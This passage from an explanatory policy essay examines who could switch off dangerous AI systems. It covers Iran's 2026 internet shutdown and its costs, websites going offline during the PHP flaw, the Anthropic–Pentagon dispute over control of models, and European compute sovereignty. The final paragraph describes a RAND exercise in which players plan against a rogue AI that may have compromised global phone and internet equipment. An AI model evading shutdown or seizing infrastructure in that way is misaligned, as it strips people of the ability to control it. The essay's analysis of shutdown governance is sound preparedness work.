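None of these would remove copies from people who refused to cooperate. Police would have to remove those one building at a time, using ordinary powers such as search warrants. Frazier (2026) argued in October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it was still dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

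### What Iran's shutdown cost

Officials with clear authority may still hesitate because of the damage their orders would cause. Players in the RAND exercise asked for estimates of the wider harm from their emergency measures. Iran's 2026 internet shutdown provides a weak estimate.

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, told a local newspaper in April that the shutdown was costing $30 million to $40 million a day, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Indirect losses were probably about twice as much. Over 88 days, the direct cost would be

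88 × $30 million = $2.6 billion to 88 × $40 million = $3.5 billion.

If indirect losses are additional, the total is roughly $8 billion to $11 billion, or about $85 to $115 for each of Iran's 92 million people.

The AP reports no method for the estimate, and Kolahi belonged to a business group with an interest in ending the shutdown. Kolahi also gave the estimate before the shutdown ended, so multiplying it by 88 assumes the daily cost stayed the same. Some businesses may have found workarounds by the end, while others had closed permanently. The shutdown's share of the losses is hard to isolate because Iran was also suffering air strikes, a US blockade of its ports and high inflation. Researchers could get a better figure by comparing firms that need foreign websites with similar firms in the same city that need only the domestic network.

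The burden was very uneven. Iran's communications minister said that about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet. A gamer in Isfahan told the AP that many people who made online videos had lost their entire income or sold their equipment to get by. In Tehran, a gigabyte of data at times cost about $7.50, around 100 times the normal price. Families struggled to reach relatives abroad. But senior officials had SIM cards that still connected them to the global internet, and the government extended these to some professions under pressure.

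Iran's shutdown disproves the strongest version of the claim that dependence makes a shutdown unthinkable. The government cut off about 90 million people for almost three months, despite heavy losses and public criticism. But its leaders were fighting a war, didn't have to win a free election, and had exempted themselves from the worst of it. Iran also kept its domestic network running, so many local services could continue. Leaders would find it harder to exempt themselves from a shutdown of AI systems that ran hospitals, banks and ministries.

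The American order of June 2026 is even weaker evidence that governments will accept serious harm. The two models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have relied on them. Even so, CEPA says the order hurt people using them to defend computer networks, and it angered Europeans. Poll figures that Frazier cites suggest half of US adults want AI development paused. But a pause would affect most of them little at first, whereas losing an AI service they used every day would affect them immediately.

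### Taking your own site offline

Organisations find it much easier to switch off something they own. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

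Each organisation faced the danger, had authority over its own site and would bear much of the cost. It could act without settling who might attack or asking anyone's permission, and could reverse the decision as soon as it had installed the fixes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. It isn't clear how much the withdrawals helped, since many other sites stayed up and installed the fixes.

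A company running a dangerous AI model would have less incentive to act than the BBC, which was protecting its own systems. The company might have to give up revenue to protect strangers from a harm it considered unlikely. This is the main argument for giving an outside official the power to order a shutdown. But an owner who agrees with the decision will carry it out faster and will know better than an official would what will break.

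### Buyers who don't want someone else to hold the switch

Customers have their own reasons to oppose a switch. Anthropic wanted assurances from the US Defense Department that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

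The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled in August that a similar designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

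The Pentagon's concern is reasonable from a military standpoint, because an army can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might alter or disable during a war. But the Commerce Department had depended on the same kind of control in June, when it needed Anthropic to disable two models within hours. If the Pentagon insists on models that their makers can't influence, the makers won't be able to stop those models in an emergency. The military could keep its own off switch, but someone would then have to persuade the military to use it.

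European governments have a similar worry about the United States. On 13 November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe plans seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that she thinks Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). That target is ambitious, because Epoch AI estimates that all the countries outside the United States and China together have only about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

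Even if Europe succeeds, it may not be fully independent. Some researchers have proposed requiring remote licences for American chips. If the new centres use these chips and the United States ever adopts the proposal, it could disable the centres from abroad.

Each new owner is one more party to persuade in an emergency. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise concluded that they would need help from other countries, including China, against a rogue AI. They wanted a private line to Beijing set up in advance because they expected international cooperation to be hard to arrange once an attack had begun. In one run, players also feared that the AI would have compromised much of the world's phone and internet equipment, so officials would need a safe way to talk to each other before they could coordinate a shutdown.
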